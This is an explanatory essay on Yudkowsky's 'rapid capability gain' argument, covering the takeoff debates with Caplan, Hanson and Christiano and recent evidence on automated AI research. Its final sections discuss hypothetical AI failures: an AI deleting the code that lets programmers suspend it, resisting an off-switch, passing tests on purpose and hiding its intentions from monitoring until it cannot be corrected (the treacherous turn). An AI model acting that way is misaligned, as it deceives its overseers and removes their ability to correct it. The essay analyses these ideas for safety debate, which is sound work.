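# Arbital's "Rapid capability gain" page: sudden jumps in AI capability and the safety measures they could break

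## What "rapid capability gain" means and where the idea was set out

Rapid capability gain is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the claim that an AI under development could become much more capable so quickly that its developers could do little to test and correct it along the way. The idea is part of AI alignment, the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Developers judge alignment mostly by observing the systems they already have. If a far more capable system follows soon after, what they learned from the earlier one may no longer hold, and they may have no safe way to find out.

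Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with his colleague Nate Soares. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, summarises the book's argument as being that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything and that success would end life on Earth. Much of Yudkowsky's more technical writing on alignment is on Arbital, a wiki for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations" that also covers logarithms, group theory and Bayes' rule. He wrote most of the alignment pages, while several people wrote the mathematics. The wiki now survives in archives and on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. The archive's index has no page titled "Rapid capability gain", but Yudkowsky states the thesis in a list he wrote for the economist Bryan Caplan in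 March 2016 and in a later interview with the podcaster Sam Harris.

### The third premise of the 2016 list

Caplan had asked people who fear one particular catastrophe why they find it so much more compelling than the ones that don't worry them. He thought several such disasters were unlikely, including unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition*, a numbered list, and asked Caplan which items he denied. Caplan posted the reply on the blog EconLog on 29 March.

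The first item on the list is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so being very capable does not make an AI kind. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that whatever an AI's final goal, it has reason to improve itself, gather resources and hide its real aims from its programmers. Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which could use people's atoms to do so without bearing them any ill will.

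Item three is headed "Rapid capability gain and large capability differences". In scenarios Yudkowsky finds more plausible than not, "there's the possibility of AIs gaining in capability very rapidly", reaching large absolute differences in capability, or some mixture of the two. He adds that people could deliberately try to prevent this and might even succeed, but that the possibility would still exist.

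Orthogonality and instrumental convergence concern what an AI would want, not whether it could get it. A paperclip maximizer with the abilities of a mediocre office clerk would have all the motives on the list but hardly any means to act on them, and its makers could notice the problem, switch it off and try again. A large difference in capability would give it the means, and a rapid gain would leave its makers no time to notice. Yudkowsky combines these points in his fourth item, where he claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not be kind by default, will do harm unless someone prevents it, and has ways to become very intelligent and powerful. By AGI he means an AI whose intelligence is general in the way human intelligence is compared with a chimpanzee's, according to Arbital's *By Likes* index. Such an AI can learn new domains, as people can.

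So a reader can fully accept the first two premises and still not be worried. Caplan held roughly this view.

### Speed, gap and discontinuity

Yudkowsky's heading combines a claim about how fast AI capability grows with a claim about how far the AI ends up above people. People who discuss it often implicitly add a third claim, discontinuity, which means that progress breaks from its earlier trend. Each claim can be true without the others.

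Suppose some measure of capability has doubled every year for as long as anyone has tracked it. After ten more years at that rate, it is about a thousand times higher (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The gap is large, but it took a decade to open, and anyone who extended the curve would have expected it. If the measure had always doubled every month instead, the same rise would take ten months. The growth would then be fast as well as large, but it still wouldn't be a discontinuity, because it would follow the existing trend exactly.

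A discontinuity can also have very little effect on the wider world. The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. If a field advances by *r* units a year and then suddenly gains *J* units, the discontinuity is *J*/*r* years, minus the time the jump took. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress, yet life outside chess did not change. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the measure also requires judgement about how to extend the old trend. A jump that looks enormous compared with a straight line may disappear when compared with an exponential curve.

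The word has a stricter meaning in mathematics. *Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post, contrasts the Heaviside step function, which passes from one value to another with nothing in between, with a very steep curve. The post says the two look alike from a distance but are fundamentally different. The difference matters to a developer only if there is time to act during the rise. A rise that takes a week is continuous and produces systems of intermediate ability, but a team that needs three months to evaluate each system could not finish evaluating any of them before the rise ended.

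Speed can do damage even without a break from trend. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes speed from continuity in its textbook and gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Today developers discover a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such flaw before deployment, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. Discontinuity matters more for who gets ahead of whom. AI Impacts connects it with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage and with a single deployment that decides the outcome, and suggests that both arguably require a large discontinuity.

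Commenters on the LessWrong post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discussed whether Yudkowsky's case depends on sudden jumps in capability. One had believed that Yudkowsky was simply confident of "discrete jumps", but was starting to read him as making a point about engineering practice. On this reading, an AI developer should not assume that a jump won't happen, just as a security expert does not accept "I'm sure nothing like that will ever happen" as a step in showing that a system is secure. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky does strongly expect jumps as well, but that the crux for him is "absolute capability and absolute speed of capability gain". His case does not rest on discontinuity itself or on any particular route to higher capability, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI more capable.

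This is one person's account of another's views, qualified by "as far as I know", but the texts support it. The 2016 premise doesn't mention trends or departures from them. In the Harris interview, which the commenter quoted at length, Yudkowsky first allowed that an AGI might gain its power in hours or a day, as the game-playing program AlphaZero had done at Go, and then said that this hardly mattered, because "a year is still a very short amount of time". He said his scenario does not happen if the gain takes twenty years, but does at something like the pace at which Go programs developed. He didn't say where between the two the border lies. The natural way to place it is to ask how long people need to test a system, argue about the results and act on them, since even perfectly smooth progress can be too fast for that.

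He also thought the same speed would make a race between developers much worse. Each would cut a little safety work to keep up with the others. Even if by a miracle the winner's AGI worked as intended, the winner would have to use it to stop the world from ending while rivals were close behind.

Readers still disagree about whether the argument depends on a discontinuity. According to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, several reviewers thought that Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes one. Sceptics say that if capability grows gradually, developers can adjust an AI's alignment as they go, so only a sudden leap is a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that alignment would fail under gradual growth too, but the person asking had found no satisfactory explanation of why. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "gradual", which can mean smooth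 or slow. Smooth growth gives developers intermediate systems to learn from, but they have time to learn only if growth is also slow.

### Hard takeoff

The older and better-known term is hard takeoff, also called fast takeoff or "foom". It means that AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in a short time, anywhere from hours to about a year. Someone who predicts a hard takeoff is claiming that the gain will be both large and fast, but not necessarily discontinuous, since it could continue a trend that was already very steep.

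Usage varies, though, in ways that matter to the argument. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI takeoff* describes an abrupt, local rise lasting minutes, days or months. "Abrupt" reintroduces discontinuity, and "local" means that the gain happens in one place instead of spreading across many projects. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical post, addresses a narrower version, in which an AI goes from the capability of a single human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours and then dismantles humanity. Showing that nothing can improve by orders of magnitude in a week would refute that version, but not Yudkowsky's "even if it's a year".

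The 2016 premise also differs from a prediction of hard takeoff. Yudkowsky joined its parts with "or", so an AI that took several decades to rise far above human ability would satisfy it through the size of the gap alone. That would not be a hard takeoff, and by the standard of the Harris interview it would not be rapid capability gain either.

### Caplan's objection, and what Yudkowsky is committed to

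Caplan (2016) replied within a day. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge. He accepted instrumental convergence. On the third premise, he saw no reason to think either rapid gain or a large gap plausible. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won the argument over foom in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars in ten years.

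Yet Caplan disagreed only "in spirit". His best point is that, taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario, so no evidence could count against the premise. Citing Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, he wanted an unconditional probability with a time frame.

The objection is sound. Yudkowsky says that certain scenarios are more likely than not, which puts their probability above one half. If rapid gain or a large gap has probability *q* within those scenarios, its overall probability is at least *q*/2. But "possibility" implies only that *q* is above zero, so *q* could be just one per cent.

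In the first comment under Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky agreed that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter. He then gave part of what Caplan had asked for. He said that he had no good knowledge of when AGI would arrive, and that nobody else did either. Pressed to infer a forecast from his own behavior, he said he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years, which from 2016 means 2024 to 2056. He considered the length of takeoff a separate question, with little correlation to how long takeoff had taken to start. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AGI passed a no-holds-barred Turing test. In such a test, a judge has an hour of conversation to probe any human ability, and the AGI passes if the judge still cannot tell it from a person.

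This improves on "possibility" because it names an observation that would count against him. But it applies only if a machine passes the test, and "pretty shocked" is not a numerical probability. Yudkowsky also weakened this check on his view, because the two-year period may never start if he is right. He wrote that he would be shocked if the world got as far as such a machine at all, since an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

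Another reader, commenting on Caplan's post, gave each of Yudkowsky's four items at most a 50 per cent chance of being true, multiplied these to get about 6 per cent for all four (0.5⁴), and concluded that there was "probably nothing to worry about". Multiplying the figures this way is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier items are true. Even if the result is right, a 6 per cent chance of the world ending is a reason to worry.

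Read strictly, the premise requires neither a discontinuity nor recursive self-improvement, sets no date, and allows that people might prevent rapid gain. Yudkowsky went further in the Harris interview, where he put "a bunch of probability, maybe not certainty" on an AGI that scales up within a year. He went further still at the end of the 2016 list, where he wrote that if nothing changes, the straightforward extrapolation is a front of self-replicating probes spreading from where Earth used to be and turning every reachable galaxy into something worthless by human standards. He granted that a happier outcome would not be extremely surprising, but he clearly meant the bleak one as the default. To support that default, he needs reasons to think that a jump in capability, or at least a very large gap, is likely and not merely possible.

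## Why an AI's capabilities might jump

Yudkowsky's most detailed argument for a jump starts from a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains by using each improvement in its thinking to find the next one.

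### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Suppose each unit of improvement lets an AI find *k* further units. The first unit leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on, for a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), so *k* = 0.5 gives 2 units and *k* = 0.9 gives 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The sum leaves out how long each round takes. Yudkowsky borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, with *k* = 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons takes about 1,150 rounds to double (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). This took two minutes, because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay and the reaction could not grow without them.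 If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached *k* = 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster for the same *k*.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's rounds of improvement to be short, since it could rewrite its own code, or rent or steal computing power, without waiting for a new chip factory. He points out that a gain of 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than a hundredfold gain once a year. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year.

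The sum also uses a fixed *k*, although researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by a tenth every round, the total levels off at about 8, even though the process began above the threshold. Yudkowsky calls a process that levels off like this an "intelligence fizzle".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In a 2021 debate with Christiano about the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky answered that there is a huge difference between *k* = 0.999 and *k* = 1.001. He is right in the long run, since the total gain stays below 1,000 at *k* = 0.999 and grows without limit at *k* = 1.001. But after 100 rounds the totals are about 95 and 105, and a developer could easily miss the difference. At *k* = 1.001 the gain per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is 58 years if a round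 lasts a month. Crossing the threshold is abrupt only if *k* soon rises well above 1 or the rounds are very short.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, Scott Alexander doubted that the nuclear comparison helps at all. Unlike a nuclear pile, which loses neutrons, an AI keeps its improvements, so any AI that can go on improving itself is already "critical" in some sense. He thought the important question was whether each discovery takes more or less time than the one before.

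Thinking faster won't shorten every round of AI improvement. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander describes a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson guesses that by the time AGI arrives, doubling the quality of AI software will take about 4 million researcher-years. But a company with enough computing power to train an AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it, so he estimates that the first doubling would take about a month. The copies might sit idle, though, while they wait for a training run to finish or for people to build a chip factory. Allowing for such bottlenecks, AI in Davidson's model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. He expects AI far better than people within another year. Davidson is on the gradualist side of the debate, but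 that last step would still fit Yudkowsky's "even if it's a year".

### Brain evolution and the chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that returns stay high. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down as brains got better. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*.

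Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when better wiring reduced the energy needed for thinking, our ancestors could have evolved smaller brains with the same abilities. Instead, their brains kept growing, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky also uses a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 per cent and the spread would take 87,500 generations, or about two million years. So if the benefit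 of each new mutation had collapsed, brain evolution would have almost stopped. However, the formula measures reproductive success, not intelligence, and Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates could have disproportionately rewarded small gains in intelligence.

Much of the human advantage may also come from a one-time gain. People reached the Moon because they could talk, write and build on what others had learned, and a species can begin to do that only once. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only barely capable of this, since they can't copy whole skills from one brain to another as AIs could.

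Christiano has a better objection, which is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales soar overnight once it does, but a company that cared about profit would have done it at the start. AI companies care a great deal about making their systems useful, so they should find such easy gains early.

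Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small genetic change gave humans access to many new fields at once, so changes with such wide effects must exist. This is good evidence that a jump is possible, but it doesn't show how likely AI developers are to overlook such a change until late. Alexander ended up thinking that we shouldn't rely much on the comparison.

### AlphaZero's day of training

In the Harris interview, Yudkowsky uses the example of AlphaZero, which is closer to the subject because people built it. Google DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go and had it play against itself, and within a day it was better than any person. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about its predecessor, AlphaGo, which contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in computer Go.

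But the day covers only a single training run, which DeepMind's researchers had worked for years to make possible. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulation of the game, every game has a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. An AI that does AI research has to run slow and expensive experiments, and even experts may disagree about whether a result is good.

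Christiano also argues that few people had put much money into Go programs before DeepMind, so a large team could quickly overtake the hobbyists and small groups. He expects fewer such leaps on the way to AGI, because companies will already be spending enormous sums. He admitted to Yudkowsky that he did not know the history of Go programs well, so this explanation is more a prediction from his theory than a finding.

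### Thresholds

An AI's capabilities may jump even if its underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, must complete 100 steps without a mistake, and its developers halve its error rate at regular intervals.

| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
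| 0.25% | 78% |

The first two versions are useless for this job, and the last one is good enough for many purposes. The programmer Simon Willison had a similar experience with two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) wrote that models sometimes get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they can suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

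Astral Codex Ten quotes a related point by the writer Gwern Branwen about the language model GPT-3. Successive models had improved smoothly at predicting text, but nobody could have said in advance which score would make a model useful. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should then choose a measure he does care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. Christiano would predict gradual progress on that measure too.

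In the example above, anyone who tracked the success rate would have seen it reach 13 and then 37 per cent before the agent became reliable. The climb from 1.7 to 78 per cent takes four years if each halving takes a year, and about a month if each takes a week. Thresholds can make the usefulness of AI hard to predict, but a rapid climb must have another cause.

### Hanson's case for shared progress

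Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. In his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers this way in 1962, had come closest to trying it. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were years ahead of others, yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and split up.

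Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also learn from one another, so no single team gets too far ahead. He asked why a small group of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's team could improve their tools but not their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. This difference is real, but an AI would still need all those small insights.

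Progress since then has matched neither man's predictions. In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed what the earlier debate had missed. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest argument against Hanson. He had overlooked that Hanson could be wrong sooner, "through rapid scaling and generalization in a more boring way". Developers had made great progress just by using far more computer chips. Yudkowsky still thinks a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself very quickly, but he no longer needs self-improvement to explain how AI becomes that smart.

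Yudkowsky counts the broad abilities of GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, who had expected progress to come from many specialised systems. But progress through scaling also weakens the case that a small project could surprise the world. Scaling takes huge amounts of money and equipment, and it first produces a series of weaker systems that people can use and study. This is much closer to what Christiano expects.

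### Christiano's case that weaker AI will change the world first

Christiano expects change that is fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now takes about 25 years to double, so annual growth would have to rise from about 3 per cent to 19 per cent before it reached 100 per cent. He argues that whoever can build a very powerful AI could have built a slightly weaker one earlier, which would already have been very valuable. He also thinks that AI will be about as productive as human researchers when it overtakes them, and that its impact should then take about a year to double, not weeks. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

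Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95 per cent of a later system's technology may have hardly any of its impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so he expects economic output to stay on trend until the world ends.

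If he is right about regulation, economic growth is a poor measure of what AI can do, but his own view is also hard to test. This is because, as Alexander observes, steady growth followed by sudden death looks the same as steady growth alone until the death happens.

### What the 2026 evidence adds

Their predictions differ more about the period before a takeoff. In 2021 Christiano said that coding assistants would start out bad, improve steadily and make programming much faster well before AI became powerful enough to end the world. So far this looks right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, describes AI that already automates a major part of AI research. He cites figures from the evaluator METR for the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. This 1,440-fold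 increase, a doubling every four to five months, is extremely fast but does not break from the trend.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) but badly at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25 per cent). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

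Suppose all research consisted of tasks like the two-to-four-hour ones, and agents did their 46 per cent of the work instantly. Research would go less than twice as fast (1/(1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9), because people would have to do the rest. If agents did 90 per cent, it could go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. So even if automation advances steadily, research could speed up suddenly when few tasks are left for people.

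Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to FutureSearch. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The two statements are compatible because the AI systems assist the lab's scientists and do not replace them. We can't tell from his remark how much faster the research now goes.

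AI is weaker at open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research question, but the original researchers rejected the results. The essay contrasts this with the agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to check. Success is also easy to check in Go, which made the game so easy for AI to learn.

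Even a real jump on one test may not be a jump in general ability. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, without changing the model itself. It changed two settings in the surrounding software, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense long sessions.

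## How a jump could defeat safety measures that had worked

If an AI becomes far more capable within a few weeks, its developers will have tested it before that and fixed the faults they found. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why they may have learned little from this about the system they end up with. In a context disaster, an AI behaves well while it is weak, then does harm once it is smarter or has more room to act.

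The page compares testing a weak AI in a laboratory to drawing balls at random from barrel A, and running a much stronger AI in the world to drawing from barrel B. Someone can use the draws from A to work out what the next ball from A will probably look like, but not what a ball from B will look like.

Testing a weak AI rather than the strong one is not by itself a good reason to distrust the tests, since people often generalize from cases they have observed to cases they haven't. Physicists rightly expect next year's electrons to have the same mass as this year's, though nobody has measured them yet. A critic of the tests has to name a relevant difference between the weak AI and the strong one.

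One such difference could be in what the AI knows. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of an off-switch. An AI probably won't try to stop developers from pressing the switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would interfere with its goals. Before then, it would pass any test of the off-switch, whatever its goals were.

### A wider choice of actions

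Arbital illustrates the problem with a deliberately oversimplified fable. Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. (Someone once proposed this in a published paper and later changed their mind.) While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling. The programmers stop this, but the AI then learns about heroin, and eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that meet its definition of happiness using as few resources as possible.

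The AI's goal hardly changes in this story, apart from the programmers' repair. What changes is the set of things the AI can do. Let *U* be the score that the AI's goal gives to a course of action, and *V* the value people would put on the result. *V* is zero if the result is no better or worse than never running the AI. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of actions that the AI can find and carry out while it is weak, and Π₂ the wider set it has later. If π\*(Π) stands for the action in a set Π with the highest *U*, the condition for this kind of disaster is:

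V(π\*(Π₁)) > 0, but V(π\*(Π₂)) < 0

The full version uses expected values, because nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Action | *U* (smiles) | *V* (human value) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with their tasks | 10 | +5 |
| Tickle people with robots | 40 | −2 |
| Give people heroin | 500 | −80 |
| Fill the galaxies with molecule-sized smiling faces | 1,000,000 | −1,000 |

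*V* is +5 if the AI can only help people, but −1,000 if all four actions are open to it, because it then fills the galaxies with faces.

Suppose the developers forbid only the worst action. The AI switches to heroin, which has the next-highest score. If they forbid heroin too, it goes back to tickling. They get a helpful AI only once they have forbidden everything that scores higher than helping, and a real list would have far more than four rows. Each ban removes one way of satisfying the goal without changing the goal. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

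Developers can miss this because of the order in which the actions become available. If they forbid tickling before the AI knows about heroin, the AI goes back to helping people and the fix seems to have worked.

A safety measure can fail the same way. In another of the page's examples, programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works throughout development. Then a more advanced version of the AI realizes that the code can only make it less successful at its current goals, so it deletes the code.

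The numbers in the table were chosen to make *V* fall every time *U* rises, but Arbital gives a general reason to expect something similar, called Goodhart's Curse. If *U* is an imperfect stand-in for *V*, picking the action with the highest *U* tends to pick one for which *U* overestimates *V*, and the problem gets worse as the range of available actions grows.

How bad this is depends on the errors. Suppose that *U* is *V* plus a random error, and that *V* and the error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The action with the highest *U* then has an average *U* of about 2.2 if the AI chooses from 10 actions, and about 4.6 if it chooses from 1,000. In both cases, half of that is real value and half is error, so having more actions to choose from roughly doubles both the real value of the AI's choice and the amount by which the AI overrates it.

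So Goodhart's Curse by itself implies only that results will be worse than expected. For a disaster, the errors must be able to grow much larger than the real value, and the actions with the largest errors must also do harm. That is plausible for a goal like producing smiles, because the most extreme scores often lie at the edge of what is possible, and the smile that takes the fewest resources to make doesn't involve a person. It is less obvious for a goal that tracks human values closely over a wide range of cases.

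If the orthogonality thesis is right, becoming smarter won't necessarily make the AI drop such a goal, even if it knows people would hate the result.

### The treacherous turn

An AI that knows this much about people can also predict how they would respond to it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resulting problem the treacherous turn, in which an AI whose goals differ from its programmers' behaves as they want until they can no longer correct it, and then pursues its own goals.

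This happens in the fable when the AI learns about heroin. It remembers that the programmers changed its goal after the tickling, and it can predict that they would do so again. It therefore gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can. With the invented scores above, giving people heroin would score 500 before the programmers stepped in, while waiting has an expected score of 10,000 if it gives the AI even a 1 per cent chance of filling the galaxies with faces.

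The formal condition for a treacherous turn differs only in what the AI expects. When the trouble comes only from new options, the programmers and the AI both expect the early behaviour to turn out well for people. In a treacherous turn, the programmers still expect this, but the AI already knows it won't. Its behaviour up to the turn may be good for people, so an observer who checks the results so far will find nothing wrong.

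The turn requires more of the AI than the other failures do. The AI needs a goal that reaches well into the future, some understanding that people are watching and could change it, and enough skill to keep deceiving them. A weak system lacks at least some of these, so there should be a period when it can't deceive anyone, and perhaps a later one when it tries and does it badly.

### Parts that fail under load

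Arbital groups the remaining cases under "revving into the red", where some part of the AI works normally at first but behaves strangely when it runs much harder.

For example, an AI might judge how likely a theory of the universe is by how simply it can be described, halving the probability for each extra bit of description. Ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less likely, but they may be enough to describe a universe so much larger that the AI's choices could affect a trillion times as many people. If the AI multiplies probability by stakes, the less likely theory matters about a billion times more. A weak AI that considers only ordinary theories would act sensibly, but a stronger one with the same rules might devote itself to universes that almost certainly don't exist.

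Extra computing power could also change what happens inside the system. A process that used to do one narrow job might become able to plan and try to take control of the whole AI. Or the AI's models of people might become detailed enough to be conscious, in which case the AI could harm those models just by thinking.

These are the most speculative cases on the page. The one about enormous universes requires a system with an explicit rule for assigning probabilities and no limit on how much an outcome can count. Companies don't build today's language models that way. The worry about internal planning applies more broadly, to any system that runs powerful searches inside itself.

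### What speed adds

All of these failures could happen without a jump. The smile story could take thirty years and end the same way. A fast gain makes things worse by skipping the intermediate systems in which developers might have seen the problem and fixed it.

Suppose the robots, the knowledge of drugs and the molecular engineering arrive five years apart. Developers who see the tickling have five years to realise that smiles are the wrong goal. If all three arrive in the same week, the AI already has an action with a far higher score, so the tickling, a mild failure that could have warned the developers, may never happen.

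A fast gain may also bypass the tests, which are meant to let only well-behaved weak AIs go on to become strong ones. If a system becomes strong while its developers still think it is weak, it will not have gone through those tests first.

Slow growth doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well. The programmers in the fable get a warning and respond by banning tickling. Arbital adds that the fastest project may have the least careful leaders. There may also be no AI that meets a proper standard. The page compares this to generating random code until some of it sorts a list correctly. None of the code passes the test, and eventually somebody lowers the standard.

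Slow growth helps against a treacherous turn mainly by prolonging the period in which an AI might try to deceive people and fail. How much this helps depends on what tests can show about a system that may be deceiving its testers.

### Danaher's objection and the con man

John Danaher, a legal academic at Galway, set out a "safety test objection" to Bostrom. It holds that developers could test an AI rigorously in a restricted environment before release, which should ensure that it poses no threat to human existence. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a hostile AI that wants to get out has every reason to pass the tests. Danaher replied that this answer has "profound epistemic costs", since it seems no amount of evidence could ever rule out a future betrayal.

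Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's response, which imagines that somebody is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. You can't reassure yourself on Tuesday by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour is from one than from the other, and here the ratio is about 1 to 1.

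Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the person is a con man. If con men never slip, you should still think so after the person passes a hundred tests with five-dollar bills. But if a con man has a 5 per cent chance of giving himself away in each test, and the tests are independent, he would pass all hundred only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). In that case, if the person passes them all, the chance that he is a con man falls from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent.

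Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the AI deceives almost perfectly, and much weaker when it deceives clumsily. An AI that has learned to recognise tests may pass them all for the same reason, so a hundred similar tests could be worth little more than one. Developers would learn most from varied tests on systems that are only just capable of deception, but after a fast gain there might be no such systems to test.

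His reply also leaves room for evidence other than short-term behaviour. Developers could monitor an AI's thought processes and keep a log that nobody can erase, to catch its first intention to hide its thoughts before it can hide them. They could also look for an internal property that, according to a theory they have good reason to trust, leads to good behaviour later. Arbital compares the log to doing business only with entrepreneurs who have worn a thought recorder since birth, so that it would have captured the first time any of them thought about fooling it.

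Bostrom is less hopeful about this. He calls the moment when an AI first thinks of hiding something the "conception of deception" and thinks the AI might quickly cover it up. Catching that thought would require a log that was already running and that people or software could already read. The faster the AI is improving, the less time there is between that thought and its ability to hide something.

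In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher developed his worry by comparing Bostrom's reasoning to a religious argument. Some philosophers argue that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to know that any suffering is pointless, since God may have reasons beyond their grasp. Danaher thinks Bostrom argues in the same way, because both deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem when a mind far superior to ours is involved.

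Danaher thinks this can lead to two opposite conclusions. Bostrom's idea may be absurd. If an AI can hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose, then perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson was already doing so, and engineers would have to give up a way of reasoning that has served them well. Or Bostrom may be right to take such possibilities seriously, in which case people should be far more worried than he is and should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between the two, but asks the people in the debate to settle how likely a scenario has to be before they should take it seriously.

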